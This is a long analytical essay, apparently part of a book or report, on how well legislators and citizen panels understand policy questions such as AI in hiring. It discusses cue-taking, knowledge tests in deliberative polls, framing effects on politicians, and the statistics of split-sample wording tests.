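The adjustment accounts for how popular each bill was and how readily each member cosponsors. It is needed because, by chance, a disproportionate share of the popular bills were assigned briefings in the second year. After adjustment, sharing a suite with a briefed colleague had almost 80% of the effect of receiving the briefing. Political scientists call following a colleague's lead in this way cue-taking. Zelizer also concludes that briefings and cues strengthen each other, but this finding depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, members who had both a briefing and a briefed suitemate were no more likely to cosponsor than members who had only one, and only 88 of the 2,080 combinations of member and bill involved both.

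Cues made a difference of 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and almost none for bills that died in committee. Members seem to have consulted colleagues when they had to vote, but Zelizer can't tell what they learned from those colleagues. A briefed member may have explained the bill to her officemate, or he may have seen her name on it and added his own, learning only that she supported it.

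Copying a colleague can still be sensible if the colleague knows the subject. An interview by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes research on legislators who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on that committee's issues. So a member who hasn't read the briefing book on the hiring bill may vote much as she would have after reading it, provided the colleague she usually follows has read it and shares her values.

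Members may also care who briefs them. In the second year, an advocate for a veterans' organisation briefed some members in place of the caucus's staffer. According to the supplement to the published article, *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (Zelizer 2018), the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4.4 points and the advocate's by 0.7. The margins of error are so wide that the two could easily have been equally effective.

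### When legislators discuss a bill

Zelizer's third experiment took place in a bipartisan caucus of first-term members. Each member offered at least two bills, and the caucus staff drew one of them at random for the member to present to the others. Sixteen members offered 45 bills, but only nine members came to the meetings. That left 25 bills for comparison, nine of which the staff had drawn for discussion.

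Members of the party opposite the sponsor's cosponsored 3.9% of the bills that staff did not draw for discussion. Discussion raised that rate by 4.4 percentage points, but it did not raise the rate among members of the sponsor's own party. The increase was largest among opposite-party members who were in the room, who cosponsored 10% of the bills that were not drawn and 38% of the bills that were.

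Zelizer's explanation is that members learn more from hearing about the other party's bills because they know less about them. That is plausible, but courtesy could produce the same pattern. One sponsor told the group that his brother-in-law had died of an opioid overdose. His bill would supply first responders with a drug that reverses such overdoses. A colleague who signed after hearing this may have learned something about the bill, or may have found it hard to refuse. The members had also picked bills they thought suitable for a bipartisan audience, so discussion might have less effect on support for a bill that divides the parties.

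Such support can disappear quickly, as it did for a bill on child car seats. The bill's Democratic sponsor presented it to the caucus and gained a Republican cosponsor, and it passed the House with two thirds in favour, including most Republicans. Activists from the Tea Party, a conservative movement, then attacked it as an intrusion on parents. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, with two thirds now opposed. They had learned how some of their voters felt, which a representative may reasonably take into account, but nothing suggests that they had learned anything new about car seats. A researcher who counted every change of position as learning about policy would get this case wrong.

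### Facts that suit the other party

In Zelizer's first experiment, briefings made little difference to members who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills. Politicians may discount facts from the other side, or the briefing may have made everyone slightly more favourable, which was enough only for members who were already close to signing. Zelizer can't tell which explanation is right because he observed signatures, not beliefs.

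Nathan Lee asked about beliefs directly in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), a national survey experiment with local and state policymakers in the United States. He presented established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. Some of these are awkward mainly for Republicans, such as the favourable evidence on needle exchanges, and others mainly for Democrats, such as most economists' criticism of rent control. Lee compared policymakers who saw the evidence with those who did not, and the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Those who saw it moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards it, whether or not it suited their party.

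In a Danish experiment reported in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues asked 954 politicians to interpret figures about public services. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the correct reading went against their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made this bias worse.

The two results may be compatible. Lee told policymakers what experts had concluded, while the Danish politicians had to interpret the numbers themselves, which left more room to see what they wanted to see. The Danish questions also touched on whether public or private providers do better, which left and right have long disputed. And agreeing with a finding a minute after reading it in a survey is easy, so Lee's policymakers may have accepted the findings more readily than they would in a committee meeting. For the hiring bill, this is an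 argument for telling members outright that the looser threshold means about 1.4 wasted interviews per qualified person, because a member who dislikes the software, or who used to sell it, might draw a different conclusion from the raw table.

### What panelists learned about chatbots

Organisers of citizen panels are more willing to test participants. The 2023 poll with Meta asked participants five questions about chatbots before and after the event, and the briefing materials contained the information needed to answer them. Chang and colleagues report the US results.

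| Question | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A way of using AI chatbots | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Challenges of using them | 51.2% | 63.4% |
| How they work | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| What "hallucinations" are | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| What data language models train on | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On average, the share of correct answers rose by 9.5 points, from 41% to 50%. It rose by 9.5 points in Spain, 11.4 in Germany and 3.7 in Brazil, where scores on one question fell slightly. The largest gains were on hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact.

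These gains are real but modest for a weekend's work. After two days of deciding how chatbots should behave, half of the American participants still could not say what a hallucination was, and three quarters did not know what the models train on.

On questions with a single right answer, gains tended to accompany a fall in "don't know" responses. Chang and colleagues infer that people were acquiring new knowledge more than correcting false beliefs, but guessing would produce the same pattern. If the questions had four options, guessing alone could explain the American gain on hallucinations only if "don't know" responses fell by 62 points, which is hardly possible because 34% had already answered correctly. A 20-point fall, however, would explain the whole gain on training data. The published scores also omit the control group, so readers can't separate the gains from what people would have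 learned anyway in late 2023, when chatbots were constantly in the news.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 points in each country, reaching 54% in the United States and 82% in Brazil. On the *Science and Technology* page of the CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the polling lab, the lab's associate director Alice Siu says this shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion".

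The country figures don't show much of a link between gaining knowledge about AI and becoming more enthusiastic about it. Germans gained the most knowledge and Spaniards the most enthusiasm, while Brazilians learned little and warmed to AI about as much as Germans did. Four countries are too few to tell whether the two changes are linked, which would require comparing individuals. A simpler explanation for some of the change is that people may have tried chatbots and liked them. The share of Americans who had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT rose from 60% to 71% over the course of the poll.

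Most opinions on specific proposals moved less than this. For example, Americans' average support for letting people use chatbots in any legal way, even without being told they are talking to one, fell from 5.4 to 5.0 on the 0-to-10 scale. Germans' average support for allowing informed users to have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 3.8 to 4.3.

### The Norwegian experiment

For *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024), Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues held a deliberative poll on three decisions that the Norwegian state might partly delegate to AI: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. Norway was not yet using AI for any of them.

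The experiment had a better control group than most. In *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen explains that all 207 participants received briefing materials and spent five hours on Stanford's online platform, but some discussed carbon capture and storage instead of AI. Both groups therefore met strangers, argued politely and questioned experts. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support for each use on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

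| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group's change | Carbon group's change | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | +0.95 | +0.07 | 0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | +0.86 | +0.06 | 0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 | +0.90 | −0.07 | 0.97 |

A rise of almost one point on a seven-point scale is large for one afternoon. The AI group ended mildly in favour of the first two uses and close to neutral on parole.

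Arnesen and colleagues link the change to what participants had learned about the concrete uses. But they measured knowledge by asking people how well they knew each subject, on a five-step scale from "very good knowledge" to "no knowledge at all". Compared with the carbon group, the AI group's self-ratings rose by 0.4 of a step for AI and by about 0.5 for how the authorities currently settle refugees and choose people for meetings. The average answer was still a little below "somewhat good knowledge". People who have spent five hours on a subject will probably say they know more about it, whether or not they could pass a test.

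The experiment shows that the event raised both support for using AI and self-rated knowledge, but not that one caused the other. The briefing or the experts could have made AI sound useful and made people feel better informed. Support rose most for using AI in parole decisions, and the survey had no question about how well people understood parole. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 61% having higher education, compared with 37% of the 24,001 people the researchers drew from the population register.

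Confidence is worth measuring separately from knowledge, because it can rise faster. Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, found that online discussion groups made randomly chosen Norwegians more confident in their judgments about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. That is welcome if their judgments also became more accurate. But a panelist who becomes more certain of the mistaken belief that loosening the threshold wastes 400 interviews is worse off than before.

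### Reading or talking

The control group in a deliberative poll usually gets neither the briefing nor the discussion, so even when the effect is clear, an organiser cannot tell whether the discussion was worth its cost or whether a good booklet would have worked as well.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer surveyed the Australian jury that considered the road through the Daintree rainforest at the beginning, partway through and at the end. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) reports that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were visiting the site, reading and hearing from experts than during the formal discussions that followed. But jurors could also talk to each other in the first phase, and they may have thought harder because they knew a discussion was coming. With only 12 jurors and no control group, the study is suggestive at best.

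Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used a neater design in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). In a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, half of the participants discussed a local airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half discussed them in reverse order. Everyone had access to the same briefing, so the researchers could survey participants between the two sessions to measure what discussion and expert answers had added. Opinions changed only slightly on the airport, which local people had been arguing about for years, and much more on revenue sharing, which few had thought about. Most people have probably thought little about screening software either, though this is less likely for those it has rejected.

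Goyal and colleagues looked at whether deliberation moves everyone together or changes who agrees with whom. Suppose four panelists rate a rule requiring human review at 2, 4, 6 and 8 before deliberating, and the four ratings afterwards are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Everyone may have gone up by one point, or the panelists who began at 2, 4, 6 and 8 may now be at 7, 3, 5 and 9. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the panelists seem to have reconsidered individually.

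Goyal and colleagues tell these cases apart with a measure called Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of panelists:

τ = (pairs in the same order as before − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

In the first case, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the second, four pairs keep their order and two reverse, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both values use the version of τ without ties.

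They applied this to the 2023 poll and to an earlier one for Meta, on virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. People who had deliberated showed more reordering than the control group on 93% of the questions in 2023 and 97% in the earlier poll. The control group's opinions tended to converge just because people answered the survey twice, whereas panelists converged on some questions and moved apart on others. This is evidence against the suspicion that panelists only drift towards the middle of their group, but it is weaker evidence that they learned. Reordering can also happen when people answer carelessly at the end of a tiring weekend, or when each person has picked up a different misunderstanding.

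To see what might be changing people's views, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from a third poll, which involved 617 participants from American colleges. Groups moved further towards a proposal when their members spoke in favour of it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. There was no comparable link for new information. The justification rating also gave credit for examples and anecdotes, so the result doesn't show that reasons matter more than facts. A speaker could score well with a moving story about one rejected applicant without saying how often the software makes such mistakes. The finding is also a correlation, and this third poll had no control group.

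### When higher scores don't mean better judgments

A panel can do well on a test that has little to do with its decision. Knowing what a hallucination is may help someone decide which sources a chatbot should use. But it is of little help in deciding whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, for which one would want to know how such relationships affect the people in them. General quizzes have the same problem in simulations of informed preferences. Even a general quiz is better than none, though, and the public announcements of the 2025 poll on AI agents don't report one.

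Organisers generally write both the briefing and the test, so they can easily end up testing only what they chose to teach. Suppose a screening company sponsors a panel on the hiring threshold. The briefing explains clearly that the looser threshold finds 75 more qualified people, but mentions the 105 wasted interviews only in a footnote. The quiz covers only the 75. Correct answers rise from 10% to 80%, support for the looser threshold rises by 20 points, and the people who learned most changed their minds most. Despite these usual signs of success, a panelist whose *w* is 1 may have voted against her own values, because nobody made sure she knew about the wasted interviews.

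A briefing from a recruiters' union could do the same in the other direction. One remedy is to let each side write half the questions and have a neutral referee reject any that are misleading or disputed. If scores rise on the 75 and stay flat on the 105, the organiser knows that the briefing was lopsided, intentionally or not.

A knowledge test shows whether a panelist knows the relevant facts, which is only one of the conditions for an informed value judgment. The organiser also has to ask each panelist for her reasons, and can give her the strongest fact against her choice to see whether she still holds to it.

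### Testing both bodies fairly

The evidence about the two bodies is difficult to compare because researchers have tested panelists' knowledge, or at least asked them about it, but have mostly inferred legislators' knowledge from their behaviour. We therefore don't know whether the legislators Zelizer studied would have scored higher than the participants in the Meta poll or much lower.

A fair test would give both bodies the same decision and the same factual questions, written with help from people on each side of the issue. Members and panelists would answer privately before and after the briefing. They would also state what trade-off they would accept before learning where the break-even point lies. Testing them again a few weeks later would show what they had retained. Each body would need its own comparison group of similar people who had not yet received the briefing.

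Committees are too small for a separate comparison group to work well. A researcher needs almost 400 people in each group, several times the size of any committee in Congress, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. Zelizer avoided this problem by using many bills, so that each member served as his or her own comparison. A researcher could do the same with facts by briefing each member on a random selection of them and testing every member on the full set.

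Testing legislators only on what they remember would also be unfair. A member with a good aide or a well-informed officemate can vote sensibly without knowing the figures, much as a panelist can with the briefing open. Members and panelists should therefore take one version of the test alone and another with the help they would normally have when they vote. If members do badly alone and well with their staff, the main concern is whether the staff are neutral.

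Legislators have a reason to refuse a test, since an opponent could put a low score in an advertisement. Zelizer kept even the name of the state out of his dissertation, partly to protect individual members. Publishing only group averages would lower the risk, and politicians do answer anonymous surveys about AI. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from the Norwegian research project fAIrgov, describes one with 1,898 elected representatives, 2,979 public administrators and 4,206 citizens. Administrators rated their own knowledge of AI highest and citizens rated theirs lowest. Adding five factual questions to such a survey would show whether the people who think they know the most actually do.

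## Testing for framing effects

With the loose threshold, the hiring software picks out 85% of the qualified applicants and misses the other 15%. A panelist may know both figures and still be more likely to approve the software if the survey mentions the 85% than if it mentions the 15%. Her answer then depends partly on which figure the question writer chose, and no knowledge test will reveal this. The organiser has to ask the question both ways and compare the answers.

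### Two kinds of frame

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing that researchers often call by the same name. Equivalence framing presents the same fact in logically equivalent words, such as "picks out 85%" and "misses 15%". Emphasis framing stresses one aspect of an issue over others. For example, one person might cite the 75 extra qualified people whom the loose threshold finds, while another cites the 105 wasted interviews, a different fact that is also true.

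The measure is the same for both. A researcher gives each person one version at random and calculates

framing effect = share choosing an option under frame A − share choosing it under frame B

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the best-known test of framing effects in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 28% of the first group took the gamble, compared with 78% of the second, a framing effect of 50 percentage points.

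The measure records only the net change in a group. If the phrase "misses 15%" puts off ten panelists in a hundred and wins over ten others who take it as a sign of honesty, the measured effect is zero even though the wording changed twenty votes. A large effect can also leave the outcome unchanged. If approval drops from 85% to 70%, a majority still approves, whereas a smaller drop from 54% to 46% reverses the result.

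Small differences in a questionnaire can change people's answers. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. In another survey, 36% of people agreed that the United States should let in reporters from communist countries, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about whether a communist country should let in American reporters. Druckman classes this second effect as closer to emphasis framing, because the first question reminds people to be even-handed. A deliberative poll could accidentally produce the same effect by asking whether human recruiters should have to prove that they are unbiased, and then immediately asking the same about software.

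He also thinks the two kinds have different implications for whether people are competent to judge. Someone who changes her mind when "200 saved" becomes "400 will die" seems to be responding to something arbitrary. But someone who favours the loose threshold after hearing about missed applicants, and the strict one after hearing about recruiters' workload, may be weighing what she has heard sensibly. Her judgment is still not informed, because hearing the other half of the case would change it, but the remedy is to tell her that half.

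### Politicians and the disease problem

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens from Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports the share of each group that chose the gamble.

| Group | Lives saved | Deaths | Framing effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
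| All politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian politicians | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Belgian citizens | 32% | 74% | 42 points |
| Canadian politicians | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Canadian citizens | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Israeli politicians | 53% | 69% | 16 points |
| Israeli citizens | 39% | 66% | 27 points |

The four-point difference between politicians and citizens could easily be chance, and so could the smaller effect among Israeli politicians, of whom only 29 answered. The politicians were also not fully representative, since about half of the Canadians belonged to the New Democratic Party, which held a third of the seats, and all of the Belgians came from Flanders. Still, nothing in the table suggests that holding office makes people less susceptible to framing.

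Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject" to common anomalies of choice than other people. They report that politicians were about as susceptible as others to gain and loss framing, but more likely to stick with whatever option the researchers presented as the status quo. This matters for a hiring bill because its sponsors can describe it as protecting the human review that applicants have always had, while its opponents can describe it as a new burden on employers.

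Another of their results shows why the difference between versions matters as well as the overall level. They asked whether the government should put another $100 million into a disappointing loan programme, and 84% of politicians said yes, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as politicians being more inclined to keep spending on a failing programme. However, politicians were no more likely to say yes when the programme had fallen $200 million short of expectations (81%) than when it had fallen $50 million short (86%). Officials in the story also projected that the extension would recover the shortfall, and the politicians may just have been more willing to believe them.

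Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified version of the disease problem to 440 local politicians in the United States. Their choices also depended on whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Reminding them of their accountability to voters made them more willing to gamble, but only if they wanted to run again. A similar treatment had made no clear difference in the three parliaments, perhaps because that sample was smaller. If the American result is right, a legislator seeking re-election may treat a risky bill differently from a panelist who has the same information.

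Expertise may not protect much against framing effects either. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) modelled three economic policy choices on the disease problem and gave them to students and professionals. A clear majority chose the safe option in all three when the wording was positive. When it was negative, that majority disappeared in two, and a smaller majority preferred the gamble in the third. Respondents with the education and work experience that governments look for in officials were about as susceptible to the wording as those without.

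None of this involved elected politicians, and having a good degree doesn't mean someone knows the subject of the question. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a review of 136 framing studies suggesting that experts might be somewhat less susceptible than students. A member who has worked on employment law for twenty years might therefore be hard to sway on hiring but as easy to sway as anyone else on the energy use of data centres.

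### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that people who respond differently to equivalent descriptions often aren't making a mistake, because a speaker's choice of description can itself give the listener information. In an earlier experiment, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson had found that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had been full before. So a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that the glass used to be full, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

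Sher and McKenzie therefore require more than logical equivalence. Two frames are equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker uses. If they fail this test, responding differently to them may be rational. "Misses 15%" probably fails it. A legislator who hears a witness describe the software this way may infer that other methods miss fewer people, since the witness thought the misses worth mentioning.

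In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make such inferences. They had 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half that boys do as well as girls. The first wording makes boys the standard that girls have reached. Participants then had to say which group was naturally better at maths and which part of the report had influenced them most.

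| Participants | "Girls do as well as boys": chose boys | "Boys do as well as girls": chose boys | Framing effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named the comparison as an influence | 51% | 29% | 22 points |
| Did not name it | 77% | 35% | 42 points |

People who did better on a separate test of understanding implied meaning were more likely to choose the group that the sentence had made the standard. This supports the idea that framing effects can come from skill at understanding other people. The effects can still do harm, since these readers drew a conclusion that the report gave no evidence for. Similarly, "the software is as fair as a human recruiter" makes recruiters the standard of fairness without giving evidence that they are fair.

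Inference may also explain part of the framing effect in the disease problem. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel argued that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain programme better than the gamble. If they also take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain programme becomes worse than the gamble, so it is reasonable to switch. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when he added "exactly" before the numbers. Other researchers have removed the ambiguity and still found an effect, so this probably doesn't fully explain the politicians' answers.

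For someone writing a brief, it hardly matters who is right. Readers guess at a comparison when nobody gives them one, so the brief should state one. "The software picks out 85% of qualified applicants and misses 15%; recruiters reading the same applications picked out 80%" leaves readers much less to infer. In a test of two wordings, the organiser can also tell everyone that a computer chose the wording at random, which makes any remaining effect harder to attribute to sensible inference.

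### Hearing both versions

The politicians in these experiments saw only one version of the problem, but committee members normally hear from opposing sides, and panelists talk to each other. James Druckman tested both conditions in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Participants who read a problem in only one wording showed the usual framing effect. The effect was much smaller or absent among those who then read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Discussion reduced the effect less when everyone in the group had started with the same version.

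Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found much the same for emphasis framing in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Their participants read an article about a proposal to limit money in American election campaigns. One version stressed free speech and the other stressed the influence of special interests. The article swayed people who did not discuss it and people whose whole discussion group had read the same version. In groups that mixed readers of both versions, the effect vanished. Even without discussion, it had faded when the researchers asked again about ten days later.

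Some evidence suggests that people who hear both sides fall back on their own values. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people about government spending on the poor, stressing either the chance for poor people to get ahead or the higher taxes. People who heard only one argument moved towards the side it supported. Those who heard both mostly took the side that matched their general political principles. This is a good result for an organiser, because a value judgment is supposed to depend on the values of the person making it.

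These findings offer limited reassurance about deliberative polls. Everyone in such a poll reads the same briefing, so in this respect the small groups resemble the ones in which discussion did not help. Panelists bring different views, and the lists of arguments for and against each proposal provide some competition. But both lists may share an assumption, such as that the employer will use software and need only choose a threshold, and discussion could easily leave it unchallenged.

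An organiser could address framing effects by writing two versions of the briefing, each accurate but with a different emphasis, and giving each version to half of every small group. Panelists would learn from each other what their version had played down. They should all get both versions before the final survey, because otherwise some may vote without knowing a fact that nobody in their group mentioned.

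A hearing with witnesses from both parties supplies competing frames, but members may not respond to them as Druckman's participants did. Unlike those participants, legislators have voters watching them. They may dismiss the other side's emphasis because of who is using it, or leave before the minority's witness speaks.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The largest experiment on framing AI for legislators measured engagement, which is easier to observe than judgment. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Some emails contained expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. Schiff and Schiff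 recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on links to further material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either the expert information or the story. Engagement was also higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The ethical and economic emails did equally well.

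The framing of AI may still make a difference to legislators despite this last result. A click shows that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to know more. A member who plans to oppose every AI bill may click to hear the other side's arguments. The two emails could even push members' opinions in opposite directions and still attract the same number of clicks. To measure a framing effect on judgment, Schiff and Schiff would have had to ask the recipients whether they supported a particular bill.

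But few legislators answer such questions. In December 2021 the same two researchers and a colleague invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey about AI, and 129 offices replied, or just under 2%. We can learn much more about an office from its survey answers than from its clicks, but the clicks cover all the offices, and the few that answered the survey may be unusual.

### Steering AI bills

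*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy enough to address. This agreement tended to break down once someone named a specific risk. Jacobson and colleagues followed AI bills through three state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and found that arguments about transparency and privacy appealed to both parties, while arguments about racial bias often divided them.

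They use the term "subsystem shopping" for one way of exploiting this. AI has no established policy area, so a bill about it can be presented as a matter of criminal justice, employment, insurance or privacy. The bill's supporters can look for the area where they have the best chance and describe the bill in that area's terms.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first told a House committee that such software could be racially biased. Opponents called this speculation, and a representative of defence lawyers said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued that the main problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The head of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose if the software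 replaced bail, agreed that transparency was "the heart" of the bill. The committee narrowly passed the bill, and the legislature passed it unanimously after Chaney agreed to changes.

The proposal itself changed along with the emphasis. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, while the amended one only gave the public access to information about it. Members who voted for the second version may have been responding to the argument about transparency, or they may have preferred a weaker law. Measuring a framing effect requires two groups to judge the same proposal, but in a legislature the argument and the proposal usually change together.

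Illinois shows the same pattern for hiring. A 2019 bill required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. It went through a House committee without witnesses or debate and passed with bipartisan support. One Republican approvingly called it a "personal protection bill". Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it. The discussion had moved from privacy to discrimination, but the amendment would also have given employers more paperwork. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried instead about the softer approach, because notifying people might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

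Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over the use of AI in insurance pricing, but gave broader support to limits on facial recognition the next year. The 2021 debate centred on racial discrimination, while the 2022 debate covered several kinds of risk. Witnesses in 2021 included insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but no academics. Six academics supported the 2022 bill. Any of these differences could explain why the votes differed.

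Jacobson and colleagues' four case studies can show how a change of emphasis accompanied a change in support, but not how much difference the new emphasis made. They also studied only bills that became law, so they may have missed many failed bills on which someone tried the same approach. Anyone advising a sponsor would want to know about those.

### "Less Hype, More Help"

A hearing's title and witness list can show the committee's frame before anyone speaks. On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The title presupposes that AI improves all three. According to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), three of the four witnesses came from industry. A hearing on the same technologies called "When Medical AI Gets It Wrong" would have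 led members to ask different questions, and the chair would probably have invited different witnesses.

The chair, Ted Budd, opened by warning that China was well placed to spread AI quickly. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, objected to the optimism because the United States had failed to double its funding for AI research as planned. His objection concerned how to get the benefits of AI, so it fit the hearing's title. The day before the hearing, an outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had sent the committee written comments calling for formal safety standards. Written comments are a weak way to offset the framing in a hearing's title, since members can overlook them more easily than a witness in front of them.

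Nobody can tell from one hearing whether the title changed any senator's mind. The senators may already have held these views, and Budd may have chosen the title because he already held them. Leach's study of earlier Senate hearings has the same problem.

### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

The US government has since renamed the subject. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order says that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal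 law already gives artificial intelligence.

That definition makes the two names equivalent, as "saved" and "not dead" are, but listeners are still likely to draw different conclusions from them. In the industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, including simple software that ranks job applicants. A panelist who reads that "Super Intelligence" will screen applications may reasonably infer that the software is better than any recruiter. She may also find it more frightening, so it is hard to guess which way the name would shift her vote.

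The equivalence may not last. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Usage is already inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would too, except when discussing systems close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

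If a federal agency asks the public about "Super Intelligence" in hiring and a California agency asks about "artificial intelligence" in hiring, they could get different answers from people with identical views. To make the results comparable, each agency would need to use the other's term with some of its respondents.

### Who can answer the frame

A committee chair frames an issue in public, where opponents can respond. They can object to the hearing's title in an opening statement, call a witness who describes the subject differently, and offer their own name for the bill. Some framing happens earlier and less visibly, in the staff memo or in a sponsor's choice of committee, but it tends to become apparent at the hearing, where the other party has good reason to attack it.

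The public has less influence on how members of Congress talk about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million Twitter messages from the public with messages from members of two Congresses. More public discussion of AI tended to precede more discussion by members, but when he separated the subjects, this was true only of AI's economic side and not of ethics. The method relies on which messages came first, so an outside event could have prompted both, with legislators slower to react.

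The organisers of a citizen panel frame the issue before the panelists arrive by choosing the question, the name for the technology, the order of the arguments and the wording of the survey. An advisory committee may argue over these choices, but panelists see only the final version. To object to the frame, a panelist has to notice it and then raise it with strangers who have all read the same text. This is harder in a weekend poll than in an assembly that can ask for another expert.

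Citizen panels have a large advantage over legislative committees in testing for framing effects, because an organiser can give different panelists different wordings and measure whether the wording matters. A committee chair cannot hold the same hearing under two titles with half of the members at each.

### A split-sample test

Suppose an organiser randomly splits 200 panelists into two groups of 100. Both groups get the same briefing and consider the same proposal, which would let an employer use the loose threshold. In the final survey, one group reads that the software "picks out 85% of qualified applicants" and the other reads that it "misses 15% of qualified applicants". In the first group, 62% approve of the proposal, compared with 48% in the second. The framing effect is 14 points, which is enough to change whether the proposal has majority support.

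Two random groups would differ a little even if the wording made no difference. The usual margin of error for the gap, where *n* is the number of people who see each wording, is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)/*n* + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)/*n*)

Here *p*ₐ is 0.62, *p*ᵦ is 0.48 and *n* is 100, so the margin is 0.137, or about 14 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 28 points. The organiser has fairly good evidence that the wording mattered, but little idea how much.

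The margin depends heavily on group size. The next table assumes the same 62% and 48% and the average panel sizes in the OECD's data.

| Body | People per wording | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee with 20 members | 10 | 43 points |
| Citizens' jury | 17 | 33 points |
| Citizens' assembly | 45 | 20 points |
| Deliberative poll | 113 | 13 points |
| Large survey | 750 | 5 points |

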